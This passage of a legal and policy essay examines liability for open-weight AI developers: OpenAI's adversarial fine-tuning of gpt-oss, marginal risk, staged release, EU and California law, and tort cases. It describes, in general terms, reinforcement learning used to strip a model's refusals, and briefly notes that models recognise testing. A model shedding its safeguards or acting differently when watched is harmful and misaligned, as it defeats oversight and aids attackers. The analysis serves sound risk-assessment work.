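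The researchers first used reinforcement learning to remove the model's refusals, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero with no loss of ability on a general science test. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory instructions in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. For hacking, they gave it puzzles that required breaking into a computer system to find hidden text.

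OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, its closed model, and with several open models. It had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives inexperienced people significant new help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, and worse than o3 overall at hacking.

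It was generally the strongest open model in biology, though often by a small margin. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran further tests, found it three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 on average when both could browse the web. Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities available to attackers but would not significantly advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level in either field.

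These comparisons have weaknesses that bias the results in opposite directions. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add. But they used a version of o3 with no refusals, to represent an attacker who had got around all of its safeguards. A real o3 customer would have faced refusals, monitoring and the risk of losing the account, so this comparison makes the additional danger of gpt-oss look smaller than it was.

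The experiment is still good evidence of what a developer can learn in advance. OpenAI was also right to expect that people would remove the refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without them appeared after the release. If someone had sued OpenAI over one of these versions, the company could not have claimed to be surprised, but it could have shown that it had looked for the danger and had a reason to think it was small.

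### What later tests can establish

The results for gpt-oss are a poor guide to newer models. In 2025, OpenAI considered all existing models to be well below the High level in hacking. But by October 2026, researchers could use the open-weight GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox. Z.ai had security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before publishing it.

As models become more capable, their safety becomes harder to establish. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That same month, Anthropic said that even after extensive evaluation it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Models have also become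 better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour during a test less reassuring.

An alarming test result matters more to a developer's responsibility than a reassuring one. If the model breaks into a realistic network during testing, the developer knows of a specific danger, whereas a failed attempt shows only that the testers did not succeed with the methods and time they had. If thorough testing found no danger, the developer has still behaved carefully, and a court should not blame it for failing to foresee what someone else discovered a year later.

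### Precautions before publication

Filtering the training data did little to reduce gpt-oss's ability in biology. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific or engineering field. It has been less successful with narrow topics, or with tendencies such as writing abusive text.

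*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that even good filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody gives it or that it finds with a search tool. Researchers are also trying to confine certain abilities to separate parts of a model, which a developer could leave out when it publishes the rest, but so far this has worked only at small scale.

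Staged release is more useful against hacking, where filtering would also make a model worse at defence. OpenAI used it in 2019 for an early language model, publishing the smallest version in February and withholding larger ones over concerns about misuse. Ramakrishnan describes a form of staged release in which organisations that run critical digital infrastructure receive a model before the public. They can use it to find and repair their own weaknesses, so the model is less useful to attackers when they get it. The benefit depends on defenders making the repairs, and small companies may not hear about them.

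Tse and colleagues combine such precautions in the framework that Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published in November 2026. They sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed its refusals or trained it for harm. The developer of a yellow model should restrict or stage its release, for example by giving it to approved researchers first. A red model has crossed a threshold such as giving serious help with biological weapons, and its developer should suspend the release.

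The assessment covers the model's abilities, where people will use it, who might misuse it and how well society could withstand the harm. An open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer cannot rely on monitoring. Tse and colleagues want developers to test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, much as OpenAI did, and to test again whenever the training methods or the tools available to the model change significantly.

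The framework is voluntary, and Z.ai has an obvious interest in rules that its own models can satisfy. Tse and colleagues also leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. Still, a framework from a leading publisher of open weights would make it harder for a similar developer to argue that nobody in the industry thought such precautions practical.

### Weighing the cost of a delay

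Whether it is careless to skip a precaution depends partly on how burdensome it would have been. The American judge Learned Hand gave the classic formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his formula, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. For a published model, only the harm that the precaution would have prevented counts.

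Suppose a developer is considering a three-month staged release, so that security companies can first use its model to find and fix flaws. The numbers in this example are invented. The delay would cost the developer $6 million. Criminals will use the model for 50 successful extortions if the developer publishes at once and 30 if it delays, and each extortion will cost the victim $1 million. The delay would prevent 20 extortions and $20 million of harm, as long as the criminals have no other model to use.

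If they do, some of those 20 extortions will happen anyway. Skipping the delay is careless if

cost of the delay < (1 − share that would happen anyway) × 20 × $1 million.

| Share of the 20 extortions that would happen anyway | Harm the delay prevents | Cost of the delay | Is it careless to publish at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20 million | $6 million | Yes |
| 50 per cent | $10 million | $6 million | Yes |
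| 70 per cent | $6 million | $6 million | Borderline |
| 90 per cent | $2 million | $6 million | No |

A fair calculation would also include the benefits other people lose while they wait. If hospitals, start-ups and other users would lose $5 million, the delay costs $11 million in total, and publishing at once becomes reasonable when more than 45 per cent of the extortions would happen anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks these benefits are a strong reason to judge developers by whether they were careful, rather than make them pay for all the harm their models do.

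He adds a second reason that applies to catastrophes. In one of his examples, a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of damage. Spending $50 million on safety instead of $10 million would cut the chance of this from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, preventing $1 billion of expected harm. But if the developer is liable however careful it was, it can lose only the $5 billion it has. The extra $40 million then reduces its own expected loss by just $25 million, so it has no financial reason to spend the money. If careful developers are not liable, the same spending may also spare it from paying damages at all.

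No one will know the real numbers this precisely, but the calculation shows what the parties should argue about. The extorted company would have to identify a precaution and give some evidence that it would have worked, and the developer would have to do more than say that other models existed.

### "They could have used another model"

According to Bengio and colleagues, most people agreed by January 2025 that the dangers of openness should be judged by marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds. A release that gives criminals nothing new does little harm, so preventing it would do little good. In the example, the developer that publishes at once has a sound defence if 90 per cent of the extortions would have happened anyway.

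But this defence depends on how good the alternatives were. A closed model with the same test scores is not a full substitute if its developer monitors customers and closes criminals' accounts. An older open model may be able to write the same malicious program but fail at later stages of the attack. A developer that relies on this defence should compare how well criminals could carry out the whole crime with each model, after removing the refusals from all the open ones.

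The defence also works badly when several developers use it. Suppose two developers are about to publish equally capable models, and delaying would cost each of them $6 million. If both delay, they prevent the 20 extortions, saving $20 million at a cost of $12 million. If only one delays, criminals use the other model and the delay prevents nothing. If neither delays, each can truthfully say that its own delay would have been useless, although together they caused harm that was worth preventing.

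American courts have faced a similar problem in cases about fires. When two people carelessly start fires that merge and destroy a house, courts generally hold both liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it. That rule applies only after a court has found each person careless, so it would not settle the matter for the two developers. But it suggests that a court need not accept "the other one would have done it" as a complete answer. The court could ask what a careful developer would do if it expected its competitors to be careful too.

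The standard of comparison also changes with every release. Özcan and colleagues call OpenAI's approach to gpt-oss a "moving target" and object that the company applied its own standards without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. The next developer could then cite those models in its own comparison. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 7 per cent, every developer could call its own contribution small, but the total would nearly double. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative risk for this reason.

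The defence that criminals could use another model instead is good when they can already download much better ones, but weak for the developer of the best open model, because its release changes what criminals can do. This is largely true even if that model lags behind closed ones, because a criminal who wants to avoid monitoring cares mainly about the best model he can run himself.

### Does liability reward not looking?

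If a developer finds in testing that its model has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into networks, and publishes the model anyway, a victim's lawyers can use the test to prove that it knew. Evidence of knowledge can also expose the developer to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when conduct is especially bad. Ramakrishnan warns that this may discourage developers from investigating risks or telling anyone what they find. He considers this particularly worrying in AI, because society relies on developers to discover dangers that few outsiders can study.

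Whether misuse was foreseeable depends partly on what a careful developer would have known. Suppose one developer tests a model and publishes it despite a bad result, while another publishes the same model without testing it. If only actual knowledge counted, the developer that didn't test would bear less responsibility. If both must meet the standard of a careful developer, and careful developers test, then failing to test is itself a fault.

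Ignorance is somewhat less useful to a developer that releases open weights, because the victim's experts can download the original model and run the missing test themselves. They could not do this with a closed model that its developer had withdrawn. They would have to use only methods available at release, since people often find better ways of drawing out a model's abilities later. The victim would also have to show that the test would have made a difference, for instance because a careful developer would not have released the model after seeing the result. American courts sometimes require less proof on such points when the defendant was clearly careless.

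These answers only partly solve the problem. A developer that tests its model and finds something alarming is still in a worse position in court than one that didn't test and might or might not have found it. Ramakrishnan also describes a related incentive to release models openly. A victim has to prove which model the attacker used, and an API developer's records may show this, but a developer has no records of how a downloaded copy is used. He argues that courts cannot solve these problems by adjusting liability rules, and that governments or independent experts need the power to check that developers are investigating the risks.

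### Two identical releases

The Control Principle implies that two developers who publish equally dangerous models after equally poor testing are equally to blame, even if criminals misuse only one model. But the argument from foreseeable misuse seems to make only the developer of the misused model responsible for the damage. Philosophers call this resultant luck, a form of moral luck in which the outcome of a choice depends on things the person did not control.

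The best response is to separate blame for the release from responsibility for the damage. Only one of the developers has contributed to a loss that somebody must now bear. Making that developer pay does not require believing that it behaved worse than the other. Few people find it outrageous that a careless driver who hits a parked car pays for the repair, while an equally careless driver who misses it pays nothing.

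Punishing one developer much more than the other is harder to justify. A regulator could avoid this by fining both for the missing tests, whether or not anyone suffered harm. Insurance could also even out the compensation. If each careless release had a one in ten chance of causing $50 million of damage, a fair premium would be about $5 million, and both developers would pay it in advance. But such insurance may be hard to get, because insurers have little experience estimating the risk and a single flaw could produce thousands of claims at once.

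Luck can also affect how much risk a release adds. If a competitor publishes an equally capable model the day before, the later release may add almost none. A developer that knew about the competitor's release when it decided to publish can use it to justify that decision. But if the developer learned of it only after deciding to publish a dangerous model, the lucky timing reduced the harm without making the decision any better.

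### How responsibility weakens with time and change

The passage of time alone does not excuse anyone. A person who hides a bomb with a two-year timer is as responsible for the explosion as one who uses a two-minute timer. The fourteen months in the extortion case matter only because of what happened during them.

The most important change is usually the arrival of other models. Suppose that at release, criminals had no equally good alternative for 100 per cent of the attacks they used the developer's model for, and that this share then halved every four months. After fourteen months, it would be about 9 per cent. These figures are also invented, but the pattern is plausible for a leading open model. The developer would be much more responsible for an attack in the first month than for the same attack in the fourteenth, because in the first month the attacker probably could not have carried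 it out without the developer's model.

The developer has to justify its decision by what it could have known at the time, so a careless release is still careless if a substitute for the model appears later. The substitute does affect whether the release made a difference to a particular attack. The developer could reasonably have predicted that competitors would catch up, and could have lowered its estimate of the harm accordingly. But it would then also have had to accept that most of the danger would come in the first few months, when a staged release does the most good.

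Other people's work can also weaken the connection, for example if the attacker relies on software that others wrote a year later to let models carry out long tasks alone. A change reduces the developer's responsibility only to the extent that careful testing before release would have missed it, so the removal of the refusals reduces it very little.

Victims and software makers also have time to protect themselves. If an attacker used a software flaw that its maker had fixed a year earlier, and the victim never installed the fix, a court might reduce what the AI developer owes. It would have less reason to do so if the developer had published the weights without warning and the attack came the following week.

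In the extortion case, the developer would therefore probably bear a smaller share of responsibility for the stolen files than if the attack had come early, though it would be just as much to blame for a careless release.

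## What product law and AI law require before and after release

European product law defines control more broadly than criminal courts do. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage that their defective products, including software, cause to people, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. But it loses that defence if the defect comes from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within the "manufacturer's control".

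### The power to supply updates

A manufacturer has control in this sense as long as it can supply software updates, either itself or through someone else. If a company sells a smart lock and two years later sends out an update that lets strangers open the door, it is liable for the resulting damage, even though the lock worked perfectly when it was sold. It may also be liable if it stops sending security updates that the lock needs to stay safe. However, the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, and a manufacturer is not liable for damage that results from the owner's failure to install an update it supplied.

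An API developer clearly has this kind of control. This is less obvious for a developer that publishes weights, which cannot alter a downloaded copy but can publish a safer version. The definition requires only the ability to supply updates, so on a literal reading, a developer that still maintains its model has control over copies it cannot recall. This would hardly matter in the extortion case, but it could matter if a hospital was using the model and the developer knew of a dangerous flaw and never published a fix.

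A manufacturer also has control over any modification that it "authorises or consents to", and an open licence usually permits everyone to modify the model. If that permission counts as consent, the developer could be liable for defects that strangers introduce. Those strangers would also never become manufacturers themselves, because that happens only to people who modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control. A court would probably try to avoid this result, and there is some support for doing so in the directive's recitals, the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law. Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to someone adding a component merely by making this technically possible or by not prohibiting it. But an open licence goes further, because it expressly grants permission.

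Under the directive, the manufacturer of a defective product remains fully liable to the victim even if a third party's act, including a crime, also contributes to the damage. The recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security flaw in a product. In that example the defective product is the target of the attack, whereas in the extortion case the model was used to attack others. A claimant would first have to show that a model capable of breaking into networks is less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

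Courts must consider foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, but the directive's recitals give only mild examples, such as a machine operator who loses concentration. They also describe foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and extortion is predictable but not lawful. The directive is therefore likely to be more useful to people harmed by a model's own mistakes than to victims of crime. It also does not cover leaked data, so a person whose private files were copied would have no claim under it unless the attacker also destroyed or corrupted them.

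Open licences usually disclaim all liability, but a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, so a delay of fourteen months would not end it.

### When free software is exempt

The directive's exemption for non-commercial open-source software would normally cover a university group that posts a model for other researchers. The group would lose the exemption if it charged for the model, or if it collected personal data in exchange and used that data for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility.

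A company cannot rely on the exemption just because its model is free. Supplying a product free of charge can still be a commercial activity, and the recitals mention products given away in a sponsoring campaign. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its API or cloud service would struggle to argue that the release is non-commercial, although the directive does not specifically address that case.

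A business that builds an exempt model into something it sells can be liable for the model's defects, while the researchers who made the model are not. This puts the cost of those defects on the first party in the chain trying to make money.

The directive's rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the original text would have started them a day later, but a correction changed the date. The 27 member states must also write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many will probably miss that deadline. Hungary adopted its law in December 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. But in September 2026, Baird (2026) counted only three countries that had finished and twelve more with draft laws.

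The delay matters because a victim generally cannot sue a private company under a directive until their country puts it into national law. Products already on the market remain under the previous directive, from 1985, which does not mention software. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software.

### Watermarks in Getty's case against Stability AI

The English High Court considered a different kind of control in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). Getty licenses photographs and puts a watermark with its name on preview copies. Some of these pictures were in the training data of Stability AI's image model, Stable Diffusion, which sometimes produced images with distorted Getty watermarks. Getty sued Stability for trade mark infringement. One question was whether Stability or the user was using the marks. The answer depended on "active behaviour and direct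 or indirect control".

Stability argued that users had control because they wrote the prompts, though its barrister conceded under questioning that he had overstated the point. Hany Farid, an expert witness, contrasted Stable Diffusion with the picture editor Photoshop, where someone painting controls every pixel. A Stable Diffusion user presses a button and loses control over what comes out. If the developer had never trained the model on pictures of dogs, no prompt would produce a dog.

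Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty. For the later versions, Stability had chosen the training data and could have filtered out pictures with watermarks. It had also made the model available and was responsible for its weights. Both sides accepted that nobody wants a watermark across an image, so users could hardly have controlled when one appeared. She concluded that Stability was the only party with control over the watermarks "in any meaningful sense of the word".

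Her finding depended on the version and on how people got access to it.

| Version of Stable Diffusion | Downloaded weights | API | DreamStudio, Stability's web app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1.4 | Stability not liable, because a research group had published them | Stability responsible | Stability responsible (version 1.4 only) |
| 2.0 and 2.1 | Stability responsible | Stability responsible | Stability responsible |
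| XL and 1.6 | Claim failed (version 1.6 was not available to download) | Claim failed | Claim failed |

Getty's claims about XL and 1.6 failed because it could not show that any real user in Britain had produced a watermark with either model. The judge inferred that Stability had filtered the models' training data well enough to prevent watermarks.

Smith accepted that Stability had less control over images made with downloaded copies, since downloaders can change the code and train the model further. But she concluded that it still had enough control to be responsible, because its choices about the training data affected those images too. She relied on control Stability had exercised before release, which is close to what Bo calls a programmer's causal control and quite different from effective control.

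Direct liability for the first versions depended on who published the weights. Stability provided the computing power to train them, announced their release and linked to the weights. But CompVis, a research group at a Munich university, posted the weights on its own pages, and Smith held that Stability was not directly liable for CompVis's doing so. Getty had chosen not to argue that Stability and CompVis were jointly liable, so the decision does not establish that a company can avoid all responsibility by having a partner publish its model. The Product Liability Directive might give a different result, because it treats a company as the manufacturer if it has a product made or puts its name on one.

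The judgment gives the extorted company only limited help. Smith distinguished watermarks from pornographic and violent images, which users may deliberately ask for. Getty's lawyers had earlier accepted that users who prompt a model to produce images of child sexual abuse are the ones who commit that crime. A man who asks a model to help him break into a network is much more like those users than like someone who gets an unwanted watermark. The case also did not concern copies whose safeguards a stranger had removed. Smith called the trade mark findings "historic and extremely limited in scope".

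Getty lost its remaining copyright claim, that Stability had brought an infringing copy into Britain, because the model does not store copies of the photographs. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge let Getty appeal this point but did not let Stability appeal the trade mark ruling. Getty's appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

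In the appeal, Getty argues that a download imports the model, whereas a customer using an API only exchanges requests and answers with a server abroad. If Getty wins, publishing weights could expose a developer to a copyright claim that it would avoid by keeping the model on foreign servers.

### What open-source developers escape under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone has suffered harm. A provider of a general-purpose model must normally do four things:

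1. keep technical documentation that regulators can ask to see;
2. give information about the model to companies that build on it;
3. have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. The exemption makes some sense because anyone can examine an open model directly. The copyright and training-data duties remain because the weights do not reveal what data the developer used or whether it had permission to use it.

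To qualify, the provider must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only research use or requires very large companies to get separate permission. The provider also must not charge for the model. Providers of some models described as open therefore have the same duties as providers of closed ones.

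The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations. An open licence does not make such a model less dangerous. Its provider must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The Act's recitals add that early notice to regulators is especially important for a planned open-source release, because the duties may be harder to comply with after release. The coming loss of control is therefore a reason to act sooner, which contradicts the argument that giving up control ends responsibility.

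If the model in the extortion case was above the threshold, the developer should have assessed whether it could help with serious cyberattacks. The Commission can fine a provider that neglects its duties, even if no criminal ever uses the model. The fine can be up to 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it goes to the public budget and does not compensate the company that lost its files.

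### Does the nudification ban apply to weights?

The AI Act exempts many open-source AI systems, but its prohibitions still apply to them. Since 2 December 2026 those prohibitions have included nudification systems, so giving a nudification app away under an open licence does not make it legal.

The ban applies to systems, so a developer that publishes only an image model's weights can argue, as the maker of an adapter can, that it supplied only a component. This is a good argument for a general-purpose model with many other uses. It is less appealing for a model trained only to undress people in images, although the ban's wording might still protect that model's developer.

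A developer's legal position weakens as it supplies more of the finished system. Stability, for example, wrote the code that users downloaded to run its later models and also offered a web app. A court could treat weights, code and an interface published together as a system, even if users had to install them separately.

The court would then have to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable safety measures. A filter in a web app doesn't restrict people who download the weights, so the measures would have to be built into the model. Stability used an automatic detector to remove sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0. That makes misuse harder, but it can't stop someone from training an adapter on new images. If the ban required measures that no downloader could undo, it would amount to a ban on publishing capable image models, and a legislature that intended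 this would probably have said so more clearly.

### Criminal misuse in American tort law

American product makers have to consider some uses they never intended. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that a car maker must take reasonable care to protect people in a crash, because crashes are foreseeable even though they aren't intended. Similarly, an AI developer can't ignore a common mistake just because its instructions warn users against it.

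Deliberate crime is a harder case because it often counts as a superseding cause, a later event that relieves a careless person of liability. American courts recognise the exception that applied to the decorator who left a door unlocked, but they have been reluctant to apply it to makers of ordinary products.

After terrorists bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, its owner sued companies that made fertiliser ingredients used in the bomb, arguing that they could have used additives to make the fertiliser harder to explode. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the companies had no duty to guard against the bombing, and that the bombers' actions, including altering the products, broke the causal link. A developer could make much the same argument about an attacker who used a model with its refusals removed.

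The developer's argument would be somewhat weaker than the fertiliser makers'. Bombers had to mix the fertiliser with other chemicals to make an explosive, but a model may be able to attack a network before anyone removes its refusals. People also remove refusals far more often than they make bombs from fertiliser. A court could therefore find the crime foreseeable enough for liability. The court would still have to find that the developer owed a duty to a company it had never dealt with, and many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses.

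California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This would help a victim if a model went beyond a technician's network test and broke into another company's systems. It would not help much in the extortion case, where the developer would blame a human criminal.

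No court appears to have decided whether a developer must pay for a crime someone committed with downloaded weights. The best-known American cases concern services that companies ran themselves. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed after a teenager's suicide, and the parties later agreed to settle. California's suit against OpenAI also concerns agents on the company's own computers. The Getty judgment covers downloaded weights, but only for unwanted trade marks in images.

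### Disclosure under California's SB 53

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. They must publish a report about each new model by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their assessments of those risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These larger developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

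Under SB 53, a developer that publishes weights has the same disclosure duties as one that offers an API, because the law covers making a model available for others to modify or copy. But SB 53 does not forbid a release that turns out to be dangerous, require a developer to be able to shut down its model, or create a right to damages. A large developer could legally publish a risky model if it followed its framework and described the risks honestly. These requirements are much weaker than the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

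The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could readily get from sources other than AI models, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Both exceptions resemble arguments about marginal risk. Even without them, the extortion of one company would be far too small to meet the definition.

New York adopted a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 normally allows 15 days. That same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers harmful, but the order does not repeal those laws.

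### Liability without fault

A developer that follows all these rules may still publish a model that causes a great deal of harm. Porcaro proposes strict liability for advanced AI, which would make the developer pay even if it had been careful. The Product Liability Directive is already strict in this sense, but a victim has to show that the product was defective. Porcaro would treat advanced AI more like blasting with explosives, which American law calls an abnormally dangerous activity. Someone who blasts rock must usually pay for the damage even if he followed every safety procedure.

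Under such a rule, a developer may be liable even after losing control of its model. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage, Alaska, and blew it up to hide their theft, damaging buildings up to two miles away. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable, even though the thieves had set off the blast deliberately. If courts treated the most dangerous models in the same way, the developer in the extortion case could not avoid liability by showing that it had tested carefully or that a criminal chose to misuse the model.

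The comparison with explosives does not fit most models. The law usually treats an activity as abnormally dangerous only if it is uncommon and remains highly risky even when everyone takes care. Millions of people use language models for ordinary work without endangering anyone. A legislature could instead limit strict liability to models that test above a set level of ability in fields such as hacking or biological weapons.

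One advantage of strict liability for open weights is that a developer could not save money by giving up control. But it might also prevent useful releases. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a model would bring its users $80 million in benefits and its developer $5 million, while causing $20 million in damage. The release would have a net benefit of $65 million, but a strictly liable developer would lose $15 million and so would not publish the weights. A company selling access through an API could raise its price to cover some of the damage, but a company giving its model away has nobody to charge. The same problem arises with any product whose maker receives little of the benefit.

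Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would publish the model and the victims would bear the $20 million loss. A government that wanted both the release and compensation could pay victims from public funds or share the cost with developers. Strict liability is easier to defend for catastrophic risks, because victims cannot sensibly insure themselves against them, though the developer may also be unable to pay.

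### Duties that continue after release

In the 1950s General Motors learned that the power brakes on some new Buicks could fail. It told its dealers to repair them but did not warn the owners. A mechanic forgot that one of these cars had no brakes, drove it and crushed a colleague's leg. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), Michigan's Supreme Court held that the company had a duty to warn owners once it knew about the defect, even though it no longer controlled the cars. The mechanic's mistake did not necessarily excuse the company.

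Many American states now recognise some duty to warn after sale. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of product law, requires a warning when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk and a reasonable person would warn about it. This duty applies only if the people at risk can be identified, they are probably unaware of the danger, they can receive the warning and act on it, and the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. The *Restatement* does not generally require a seller to recall a product unless a law or regulator does.

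This duty fits open weights well when the danger is to honest users. If a developer finds that its model gives dangerous medical advice, it can post a warning on the download page and contact the companies it knows are using the model. But warning the extortionist would be useless, and the developer does not know who the possible victims are, so it cannot warn them directly. It could still tell software makers about specific flaws the model can exploit, so that they can fix those flaws for everyone.

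CompVis warned on its download page against using the Stable Diffusion weights in products without extra safety measures, and its licence prohibited certain harmful uses. But under the Product Liability Directive, a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

A developer can also delete its own download page and ask other websites to take down copies, but it may have no legal right to insist, because a permissive licence allows others to keep distributing the model. Under European product law, a recall does not create a presumption that a product was defective, and releasing an update or a better product does not by itself prove a defect. This reduces any worry developers may have that withdrawing a model would look like admitting it was defective.

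Publishing detection tools is mostly voluntary. The AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images or sound, including open-source ones, to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. These marks could help people identify a fake photograph, but not an attack on a network. None of these laws clearly requires a developer to publish a tool for recognising altered copies of its weights. Such a tool could help websites find the stranger's copy, but he could also use it to check whether he had disguised the copy well enough. Giving the tool only to hosting companies and investigators might be better.

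Reporting to the authorities is the continuing duty that most resembles superior responsibility. The table compares it with the duties to warn and update.

| Rule | When the duty arises | What it requires | After control has ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to warn after sale | The seller knows or should know of a substantial risk | A reasonable warning to people it can identify and reach | Continues |
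| Product Liability Directive | A product needs an update to stay safe | No duty to update, but possible liability for a missing update | Applies only while the manufacturer can supply updates |
| AI Act, for models with systemic risk | The provider learns of a serious incident | A report to regulators, with possible corrective measures | Continues, though the provider may not hear of the incident |
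| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | A report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Continues, though most incidents are too small to count |
| Superior responsibility | The superior knows, or in some cases should know, of subordinates' crimes | Prevention, punishment or a report to the authorities | Does not cover crimes committed after control ended |

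A commander's duty to report depends on having authority over the person who commits the crime, but a developer's does not. A commander's report is meant to lead to an investigation and punishment, while a developer's may be most useful for preventing the next attack, even if the police never find the last attacker.

Suppose that six months after release, a researcher had told the developer in the extortion case that the stranger's copy was circulating and could break into company networks. The developer could have asked the website to remove the copy, told software makers which flaws it exploited, and informed the police. If the developer did nothing, the extorted company would have a complaint about that silence, separate from any about the release. To win damages for it, the company would still have to persuade a court that the developer owed it a warning, and that a warning would probably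 have prevented the attack eight months later.
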